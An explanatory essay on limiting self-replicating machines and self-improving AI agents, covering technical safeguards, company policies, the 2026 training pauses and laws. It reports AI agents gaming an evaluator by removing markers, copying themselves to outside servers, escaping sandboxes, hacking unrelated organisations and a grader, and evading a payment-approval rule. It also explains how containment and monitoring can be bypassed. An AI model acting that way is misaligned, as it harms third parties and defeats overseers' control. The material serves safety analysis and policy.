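Error correction repairs a blueprint so that the machine doesn't have to discard it. The simplest method stores three copies and takes a majority vote on each bit, which triples the storage. The vote goes wrong only if two copies have an error in the same place. At an error rate of $10^{-12}$ per bit, the probability of that is about $3\times10^{-24}$, and the expected number of altered blueprints among 2.4 million falls from 2,400 to about seven billionths. A Reed-Solomon code, which spacecraft use, can add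 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and correct up to 16 wrong symbols in each block, for about 14 per cent more storage. Ellery and Eiben recommend five copies of the blueprint with several additional layers of correction.

These figures cover only random errors in the blueprint. They don't apply if the checker is broken and approves everything. A machine that deliberately redesigns itself can compute a new checksum for its new design, and so can a person who tampers with the design. A digital signature is harder to forge because signing a blueprint requires a secret key that the owners keep, and the machine can only check signatures. However, a signature doesn't prevent changes if the machine can remove its checker.

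Some inherited changes never appear in the blueprint. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix as saying that a faulty robot arm might build new arms with the same fault. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that cause others to misfold without any change in DNA. A checksum of the blueprint would not detect these faults, so catching them requires measuring the finished parts, preferably against a standard that the machines did not make.

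Machines that copy themselves by inspecting their own bodies are especially vulnerable to random faults. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Peter Silcox warns that a fault might disable the part that prevents evolution, and every later copy would then lack it. Designers should spread this safeguard over many parts, so that a copy without it doesn't work at all.

Encryption can make errors in a blueprint fatal in the same way. In an unencrypted blueprint, one wrong bit might make a strut slightly longer, and the machine may still work and pass on the change. With a suitable code, one wrong bit scrambles much of the decoded instructions, so the machine can't build anything from them. Some codes don't do this, and one wrong bit produces only one wrong bit after decoding. The machine needs the key to read its own blueprint, so an intelligent machine might decode it, edit it and encode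 it again.

Designers can make evolution less likely in other ways. Von Neumann preferred a tape that lists construction steps, because changing an early step can have a large effect and changing a late step a small one, and this range makes it easier for the machines to evolve. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* therefore suggests using a plan of the finished machine when safety matters more than the ability to evolve. Merkle has advised against letting replicators exchange parts of their designs, as organisms do through sex.

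### Limits on learning and lifetime

Even exact copies can come to behave differently if they learn. To prevent this, Ellery and Eiben propose training the machines' neural networks beforehand and building the resulting weights into the circuits. They have tested the approach with two artificial neurons that steer a small robot around obstacles. They would also let the machines receive messages but not transmit to one another, so that the machines can't pool their computing power.

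Fixed weights stop a machine from adapting to ground its designers did not expect. They also cause a manufacturing problem, because printed circuits differ slightly and need adjusting. Any mechanism that adjusts the weights could also let the machine learn. A factory could tune each circuit once and then lock it, but in a self-replicating industry the machines also make the tuning equipment.

Ellery and Eiben considered allowing learning and evolution in a restricted form, guided by a carefully written test. They were sceptical because "partial control is more dangerous than no control", since it creates an illusion of safety. This is too strong as a general rule, because their own kill switches also give only partial control. But it is a fair warning to owners who would release more machines because they trusted the test.

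A limit on lifetime has to cover descendants as well as individual machines. If every machine makes one copy a year and shuts down permanently after its fifth copy, the population still grows by a factor of 1.97 a year, because each copy starts with a full five years. The factor would be 2 if the machines lasted forever. An end date shared by all copies, such as midnight on 31 December 2040, works much better.

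A generation counter gives each copy a number one lower than its parent's and prevents copying at zero. By itself it doesn't limit the population, because the first machine could go on making first-generation copies indefinitely. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* therefore recommends limiting the number of offspring too. With at most $k$ copies per machine and $g$ generations, the total number of copies is at most

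$$k+k^2+\dots+k^g$$

If each system makes two copies of itself, five generations produce 62 descendants. If each makes 20 copies, five generations produce nearly 3.4 million, so a generation counter that seems strict can still allow a very large population.

Selection would strongly favour a machine with a broken counter, because it could keep copying after the others had stopped. Ellery and Eiben treat the counter as a critical function and suggest protecting it by keeping several copies of it and taking a majority vote. A clock is also vulnerable because someone might set it back.

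### The Foresight Guidelines

Many of these safeguards appear in the Foresight Guidelines, which grew out of a 1999 workshop in Monterey, California. The version in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives six design rules for molecular machines:

- Encrypt any blueprint that a replicator carries, so that a copying error scrambles it.
- Encrypt instruction sets to discourage theft and irresponsible copying.
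- Discourage mutation outside sealed laboratories.
- Make replicating systems keep audit trails.
- Build in safety mechanisms, such as dependence on an artificial fuel or vitamin, dependence on broadcast instructions, control signals that run through the whole device so that its parts can't work separately, and end dates.
- Keep designs and technical skills from spreading by accident.

Some of these rules work well together. Vitamins limit numbers even if a blueprint changes, and an audit trail helps people trace where a faulty machine came from. But none of the six sets a maximum number of copies, although limiting proliferation is a separate design principle. Encryption can also hinder an audit, because inspectors can't read a blueprint without its key.

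In 2004 the Foresight Institute, the non-profit behind the guidelines, rewrote them as scorecards on which developers rate their own compliance from 0 to 5, so a developer that ignored the rules could still give itself a good score. The earlier version had discouraged evolution in manufacturing systems, whereas the scorecards say that replicators should be incapable of it. They also say that developers should avoid replicators except in approved and controlled circumstances.

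In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) accepts that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls, so he wants monitoring and defences that can respond to an attack. Built-in limits are better protection against accidents, because a developer who wants a safe machine has no reason to remove them.

### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

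The 2004 guidelines drew on *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper published that year by Phoenix and Eric Drexler, whose own warning had made grey goo famous. According to Drexler's summary in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), the paper's message is that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that don't replicate themselves.

A free-living replicator has to carry its own blueprint, find its own materials and energy, and build every one of its parts. In a factory, each machine can do one job and share power, purified materials and instructions with the other machines. Small machines make small parts, and larger machines join them into bigger ones, up to full-sized products. Those products could include the parts for another factory, just as blacksmiths use their tools to make more tools. Output could therefore still grow exponentially, but a machine taken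 out of the factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket", as the Foresight Institute put it.

If this is right, developers have little reason to build the dangerous kind of replicator, and an accidental outbreak of grey goo becomes very unlikely. The efficiency claim is plausible because specialised machines usually outperform general ones, but nobody has built either system to compare them. The argument also doesn't rule out replication by a whole factory. An automated factory that can gather materials and build its successor without outside instructions is a large replicator, even though none of its parts can copy itself.

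People could still deliberately misuse such factories, and Jacobstein thinks the main danger would be what people made in them, including large quantities of cheap weapons. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* reports that Ray Kurzweil, who wanted replicators for defence, considered the move away from them largely political. Even if he was right about the motive, the engineering argument depends on how well the factories would work.

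### How much benefit the limits remove

Ellery and Eiben reject a single production centre for the Moon because it loses much of the appeal of self-replication. How much it loses depends on how many machines people need. Suppose a centre builds 1,000 machines a year, while a self-copying population starts with one machine and triples every year.

| Years | Machines from the centre | Self-copying machines |
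|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 243 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 6,561 |
| 9 | 9,000 | 19,683 |
| 13 | 13,000 | 1,594,323 |

The centre would produce 5,000 machines sooner than self-replication would, but it would need a thousand years to produce a million. This comparison leaves out the cost of sending the centre to the Moon, which could be far higher than that of sending one small replicator.

Vitamins preserve more of the benefit. If a factory can make a fraction $C$ of its own mass, each tonne of imports yields

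$$A=\frac{1}{1-C}$$

tonnes of new factory. At 90 per cent closure that is 10 tonnes, and at 95 per cent it is 20. With the 50 tonnes of deliveries a year in the earlier example, the owners get ten new factories annually instead of half of one. They lose exponential growth but keep a twentyfold gain.

A manufacturer loses very little by preventing heritable change, but people who work on evo-replicators need that change, so a production centre is a more suitable limit for them. Fixed weights are a bigger drawback for both, because even a machine that only makes solar panels may need to learn to handle unfamiliar soil.

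### Quotas, closed environments and protected cores in software

The coding agent's owners can use a copy quota instead of a production centre. They run a launcher program that the agent can't change, and only the launcher has permission to start new copies. It refuses requests when five copies are already running. It must also reserve a place in the quota before starting each copy. Otherwise, it could receive two requests at once while four copies are running, approve both, and bring the total to six.

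A launcher should also refuse to start new copies if it can't get a reliable count of those already running. The Xerox worm did the opposite, starting more copies when a cable fault split it. Refusing is safer, but a network fault can then stop legitimate work.

The quota applies only to computers where the launcher controls what runs. The Palisade agents copied themselves onto other servers, where a quota on the first machine would not have covered them. The owners therefore also need a closed environment that keeps the agent away from other machines, login details and most of the internet. This makes the agent less useful, since it can't look up a manual or test a website. Any connection the owners open for such work could also let the agent escape.

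Owners can limit a connection without closing it. A cap of 1 gigabyte a day on outgoing data would leave room for most programming work, but an agent would need almost four months to send out a 119-gigabyte model. The cap helps only if the weights are private, because an agent that runs on an open-weight model could send out just its small harness and download the model from somewhere else.

A protected core is a part of the system that the agent can't edit. It might contain the evaluator, the logs and the rules about permission, preferably on a separate computer. The agent could submit new versions of itself to that computer but not write anything else there. A Gödel machine has no such core. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a fixed evaluator, but an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which is a reason to have the core collect its own measurements as well.

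An agent can also bypass the core without changing it. Suppose the core makes the agent ask a person before sending a payment. The agent writes a separate payment program to finish its work faster, and that program doesn't contain the rule. A check of the core would find nothing wrong. It is safer to put the limit on the bank account, so that the bank requires a person's approval for every payment, whichever program requests it.

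### Physical safeguards that software lacks

Some safeguards for physical replicators also work quite well in software. A company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers has something close to a broadcast architecture, because copies of the harness stop working when the company cuts off their access. Computers can check a program's signature before running it, much as a replicator would check its blueprint. But when an agent improves itself, every accepted rewrite needs a new signature. If an automatic evaluator signs the rewrites, the signatures are only as reliable as the evaluator's judgement.

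Vitamins, the supplies a replicator needs but cannot make, have no real counterpart in software. A self-replicating factory uses up a vitamin such as salt, so a hundred factories need a hundred times as much. An access key doesn't run out, so one leaked key could serve any number of copies until somebody cancels it. Owners can issue single-use keys, but then the protection comes from the server that checks them, as in a broadcast system. Every copy does need its own share of computing power, but that power can be bought elsewhere or stolen.

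Software also doesn't wear out, so wear won't stop a program before its end date, as a failed bearing can stop a machine. If a program keeps its generation counter in its own files, anyone who restores an old backup also restores the old count. Distance offers little protection either, since the Palisade copies each took less than an hour to cross between continents.

An open-weight agent running on rented or stolen computers therefore lacks nearly all the physical safeguards. Its makers can't withhold an ingredient, stop a broadcast or wait for it to break down. They can build limits into the version they release, but anyone with the files can remove them. After that, only the computers' owners can stop the agent.

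## Thresholds, pauses and laws

When people can't build a reliable limit into a system, they can still impose one from outside through a company policy, an agreement between rivals or a law. An outside limit has four parts:

- Definition: someone states the capability or event that triggers the limit.
- Measurement: someone checks whether it has happened.
- Authority to stop: someone can halt the work, even if its owners would rather continue.
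- Authority to restart: someone decides when the work may resume, and on what evidence.

The threshold suggested earlier for the coding agent is the ability to copy itself to an outside computer. The agent's owners still have to decide who tests each version, who can stop the runs, and what would have to change before they restart.

A threshold also has to allow for the time people take to act. Suppose that an ability becomes dangerous at level $L$ and doubles every $T$ months, and that people need $d$ months to measure it and stop the work. The threshold can then be no higher than

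$$L\cdot2^{-d/T}$$

With a two-month delay and an ability that doubles every four months, the threshold is 71 per cent of the dangerous level, $L$. If progress becomes twice as fast, the threshold falls to 50 per cent of $L$. A company that kept the old threshold would stop when the ability was 41 per cent above $L$.

### Red lines on copying and self-improvement

In 2017 AI researchers met at Asilomar, where the DNA conference had taken place in 1975, and drew up 23 principles for AI. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to recursively improve or to copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity, but it does not list any measures.

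The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed a stricter rule in Beijing in March 2024. Under the rule, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both making exact copies and building new systems of similar or greater ability. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

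The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 but left the choice of lines to them. Its organisers' examples included a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. By early December 2026, governments had announced no such agreement.

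The Asilomar and Beijing texts give different answers for systems that already exist.

| | Asilomar Principle 22 | Beijing statement |
|---|---|---|
| The Darwin Gödel Machine, in a sandbox with time limits | Allowed, if the sandbox counts as strict control | Doubtful, because nobody approved each rewrite |
| An open-weight model that turns out to be able to copy itself | Probably not covered, since nobody designed it to | Over the line once it can do so without approval and help |
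| AI research in which people approve and help with each new model | Allowed under strict controls | Allowed |

The Asilomar wording depends on what the designers intended, so it misses abilities that appear unplanned. The Beijing wording is a better test of danger because it covers whatever a system can do, but it's harder to satisfy. The Palisade experiments suggest that some open-weight models already violate it, and nobody can withdraw those models now that they have been released.

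"Human approval" is also ambiguous. It could mean approving a run of 80 rewrites in advance, in which case nobody has specifically approved a rewrite that removes a safeguard. It could also mean approving every rewrite, but a tired reviewer who clicks "yes" 80 times complies with that rule and adds little safety. The Beijing requirement of human assistance is stronger, since a fully automatic loop violates it even if someone approved the loop.

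All three texts are mainly definitions. The Beijing scientists wanted governments to register large models and training runs, which would help with measurement, but none of the texts gives a particular body the power to stop or restart a project.

### Replication in the companies' own frameworks

AI companies' policies assign all four parts, mostly to the companies themselves. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the developers whose policies cover AI that autonomously improves AI. These policies have kept their thresholds for AI research but removed or weakened those for replication.

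The first version of OpenAI's policy, the 2023 Preparedness Framework, tracked "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself and survive. In April 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics, and as Air and colleagues point out, this ability no longer determines whether a model can be released. AI self-improvement remained a tracked category with two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months. At Critical, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

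Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. According to Air and colleagues, the 2024 version downgraded autonomous replication to a "checkpoint", which did not by itself require those safeguards, and the February 2026 version removed replication from that set of thresholds. The threshold for AI research is now a doubling of the pace of progress, and Anthropic told investors in November that it had met this threshold.

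The February version also changed Anthropic's commitment to pause development if safeguards are not ready. The company had previously promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did. It now says it would not pause without a significant lead over them.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had a level for models that could rent computers and sustain additional copies of themselves. The 2025 revision dropped that level but kept its levels for AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* quotes the company's description of the research risk, which is that people could build or spread other powerful models unsafely by misusing models that speed up AI progress.

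There is a reasonable case for removing the replication threshold, because an agent that can copy itself but do little else is mostly a nuisance, and thresholds for hacking would catch many of the agents that could spread. But Anthropic dropped it at a poor time, in the same month that it released Opus 4.6, which later got the best results in Palisade's replication tests. A separate threshold would at least have obliged the company to keep measuring replication ability and publish the results.

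### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible.

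On 18 August OpenAI announced a pause. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also moved resources to safety. The pause covered only some training (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026) and mainly affected reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's own account, describes a two-week pause, with the largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

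After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. It then stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, but did not stop training altogether.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September. It was broader than the first and covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that used a configuration error to get limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to agents that had been probing government websites. The two accounts may describe different parts of the same series of problems.

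OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days over security concerns. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said that agents had escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet, and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut the training environments off from the internet, and resumed training on 1 October. It calls this arrangement an "offline world" in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October.

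| Pause | What prompted it | What stopped | Length | Who decided to restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks, longer for one large run | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins at three organisations | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | A model's access to the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI |
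| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |

These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI later said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that month. The September pause also had a definite purpose, and the escapes it uncovered probably justified losing 11 days of training.

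But the three earlier pauses responded to incidents, whereas a threshold is supposed to stop the work before one happens. The repairs also mainly made it harder for agents to get out. Training without internet access does little to change whatever made hundreds of agents willing to attack a company unrelated to their task.

Outsiders also had little part in the restart, which OpenAI announced three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, had reported on an earlier trial review of OpenAI's internal safeguards. The Straits Times reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

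### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced the last pause in the table on 30 November. Its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved to safety and security work, that more than 100 other employees would follow, and that Anthropic had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued. The delay was still in effect in early December, and Amodei had said he would extend it if the work was not far enough along by January.

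The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't check whether it changed. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The blog accepts that the delay happened, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic still released two new models in November.

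A delay to pretraining may also postpone dangerous capabilities by less than the length of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model from his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone them by only two or three days. Research continues during the delay, so the eventual training run starts from better methods. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Even so, the delay matters more for the security work it allows than for the time it adds.

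### Waiting periods

Anthropic also adopted a rule aimed at recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let an agency extend the wait. He calls this a speed limit, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

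The older model continues to do research during the wait, so a 14-day wait costs less than 14 days of progress. Suppose that each new model makes research $s$ times as fast as the one before. In a wait of $w$ days, the older model does the work that the new one would have done in $w/s$ days, so the wait costs

$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

If $s=1.5$, a 14-day wait causes a delay of about 4.7 days per generation. The table compares the total delay over six generations with Lifland's median estimates for two milestones.

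| Waiting period | Simple formula, six generations | Lifland: AI does all AI research | Lifland: AI does nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4 weeks later | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | 4 to 6 months later | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

The close agreement in the last column is partly due to the choice of 1.5, and Lifland stresses that his estimates are very uncertain. Still, both calculations suggest that the longer wait would gain months.

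The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver needs to stop. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely dangerous AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and under the formula the real gain would be smaller.

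Waiting periods are easier to apply than most thresholds, because it is easier to check whether a model has existed for 60 days than whether it is dangerous. People can still dispute whether a model is significantly more capable than the last one. They can also dispute whether a project counts as safety research, since a better method for monitoring models, for example, might also be useful for training them.

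### Proposals for industry-wide limits

In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. First, every leading AI company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, as banks do with some of their supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He links the plan to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and defines pacing as leaving enough time to make models safe and for outsiders to confirm that they are.

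Amodei also believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, now that researchers can study real cases of deception and hacking. He thinks the common objection to slowing down, that nobody would know what to do with the time, was a good one in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries people. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists what he would use the time for: better-run operations, alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people want), studying what happens inside models, and better tests.

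In November he turned the plan into five principles for a law. Besides the waiting period and embedded evaluators, the law would make independent testing compulsory and require companies to assess risks before training a model or using it internally. The government could block releases, training runs or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. The last principle would stop models from passing certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

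This is the most complete of the proposals, since it has outsiders do the measuring and gives the government authority to order a stop. Its weak part is the definition, because Amodei leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency and suggests no values, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but expects contested judgements because the science of assessing such risks is immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure.

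OpenAI published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want limits on how much smarter than people AI can become. These limits could rise as safety measures improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would need safeguards before each step up. In practice, they would have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to continue.

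To define the steps, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the word that actually comes next at each of $N$ places, its perplexity is

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{p_i}\right)^{1/N}$$

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and models that predict text better have lower scores. Perplexity is easy to measure and harder to argue about than "intelligence". But two models can predict text equally well while one has had far more training in hacking, and a better harness can improve an agent without changing the model's perplexity. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still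 monitor the model, which has become harder as models improve.

Some companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution by AI to better models, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). AI development passed any threshold based on the broad meaning years ago, and waiting for one based on the narrow meaning might leave no time to respond. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, began a project in August 2026 because nobody had agreed on which signs of self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes a plan to work out thresholds with developers and governments, along with procedures for responding when a system reaches one. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish routine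 AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

In their October paper for RAND, Sarma and colleagues look for policies that would work reasonably well whether self-improvement turns out to be fast or slow. They also point to a danger that a capability threshold would miss. An AI agent that does research inside a company has insider access to its code, data and models, so an attacker who took over the agent could subtly influence the systems that come after it.

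*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, focuses on the government's capacity to act. It proposes giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year and having it issue guidelines on managing rapid improvement. A government with the legal power to stop a training run but no staff who understand the tests would have to rely on the company's advice about when to stop it.

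### Those who reject a slowdown

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. As quoted by Freedom Bunker, a partisan news site, he objects that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy but none on doing the same for the regulators who would hold the kill switch. He also argues that rules written with today's leading companies would protect those companies from newcomers, who can't afford as many lawyers.

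Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, so a small firm would not need the lawyers until it caught up. That is also when it would start to threaten the leaders, so Le Pogam's worry still applies. His point about regulators works better against secret or arbitrary decisions than against regulation in general. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking a model, and courts could review its decisions.

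Other critics doubt that there is much to slow down. Scribner reports their view that companies have automated a lot of coding, and that this is no sign of approaching doom. If they are right, a waiting period would sacrifice little, because using the new model sooner would add little to the research. In the formula, $s$ would be close to 1 and the delay close to zero. A complete halt would sacrifice much more, so this argument is stronger against a halt than against a waiting period.

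Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He would resume, as slowly as possible, only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei never explains why he is confident about safety, or how he would find out that he was wrong.

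### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that sell or release large general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Its developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. The possible risks listed in the Act's introductory text include models that copy themselves or train other models. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

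European law therefore comes closest to providing all four parts, but its definition fits self-improvement poorly. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved without training a model, so a count of training operations would not measure its gains. The Act also exempts much of the research and testing that companies do before they put a model on the market, which is when a model would help build its successor.

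The United States has no federal law of this kind. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that encourages internal controls and outside checks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. The framework must cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the law gives no official the power to stop a training run. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on safety plans and incident reports.

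thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 that is separate from its own policy. A company can do this honestly, but it might put its ambitious promises in the document that nobody can enforce.

China's rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public. Some of these services need a security assessment and must register with the authorities. The rules do not cover systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public. A government safety framework from 2024 lists self-replication among the ways people could lose control of AI, but the framework is not binding.

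None of these laws limits how many copies of itself an AI system may make or how fast it may improve itself. Ordinary criminal law can, however, punish people for releasing programs that copy themselves onto other people's computers without permission. In 1990 an American court convicted Robert Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for releasing such a worm. The same law covers someone who deliberately releases an AI worm today. The law is much less useful if a company's agents break in against the company's wishes, because prosecutors generally have to show that a person intended the access. Criminal law also punishes people only after the copying has happened.

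In early 2025, some experts doubted that Congress would fill the gap. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, researchers questioned 24 American specialists about 11 kinds of legal measure. The specialists were pessimistic about most of them and became more so over three rounds of questions. They answered before the incidents of 2026, which have led at least some companies to ask for laws that would bind them.

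### Checking compliance and keeping up with rivals

A binding rule needs measurements that don't come only from the company it regulates. Without them, incidents can go undisclosed for months. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it.

Embedded evaluators are meant to fix this, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit them. But thezvi reports that the companies have withheld some of what an employee would see, partly to protect commercial secrets. Unlike a bank supervisor, who has a legal right to the books, an evaluator admitted voluntarily can lose access. Tech Trenches similarly complains that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research under the 14-day rule, and that compliance is voluntary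 unless the computer system enforces it.

Inspectors could detect a large training run from records of the thousands of specialised chips and the large amount of electricity it uses. They would find it far harder to tell whether the chips in a data centre were running a model for customers or for research on its successor. A coding agent that rewrites its harness on rented machines might leave no sign that an inspector could recognise. IFP wants the federal centre to help lead a consortium on verification technology. The consortium would have to deal with problems like these before governments could rely on a detailed treaty.

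Competition limits how long one company can pause on its own. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) cites pressure from investors and competitors as the reason Anthropic paused for 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends. Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing its delay. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

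Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are at most a few months apart, and six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that delayed alone for six weeks could therefore lose half of a three-month lead over an American rival. If a law delayed every American company by two months, the gaps between them would stay the same, but the country would lose between a sixth and a third of its lead over China.

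Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States might have over China. If he is right, American law can't provide enough time unless China slows down too. So far the two governments have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They could use it to report an escaped replicator, but not to inspect each other's laboratories or require each other to stop a training run.
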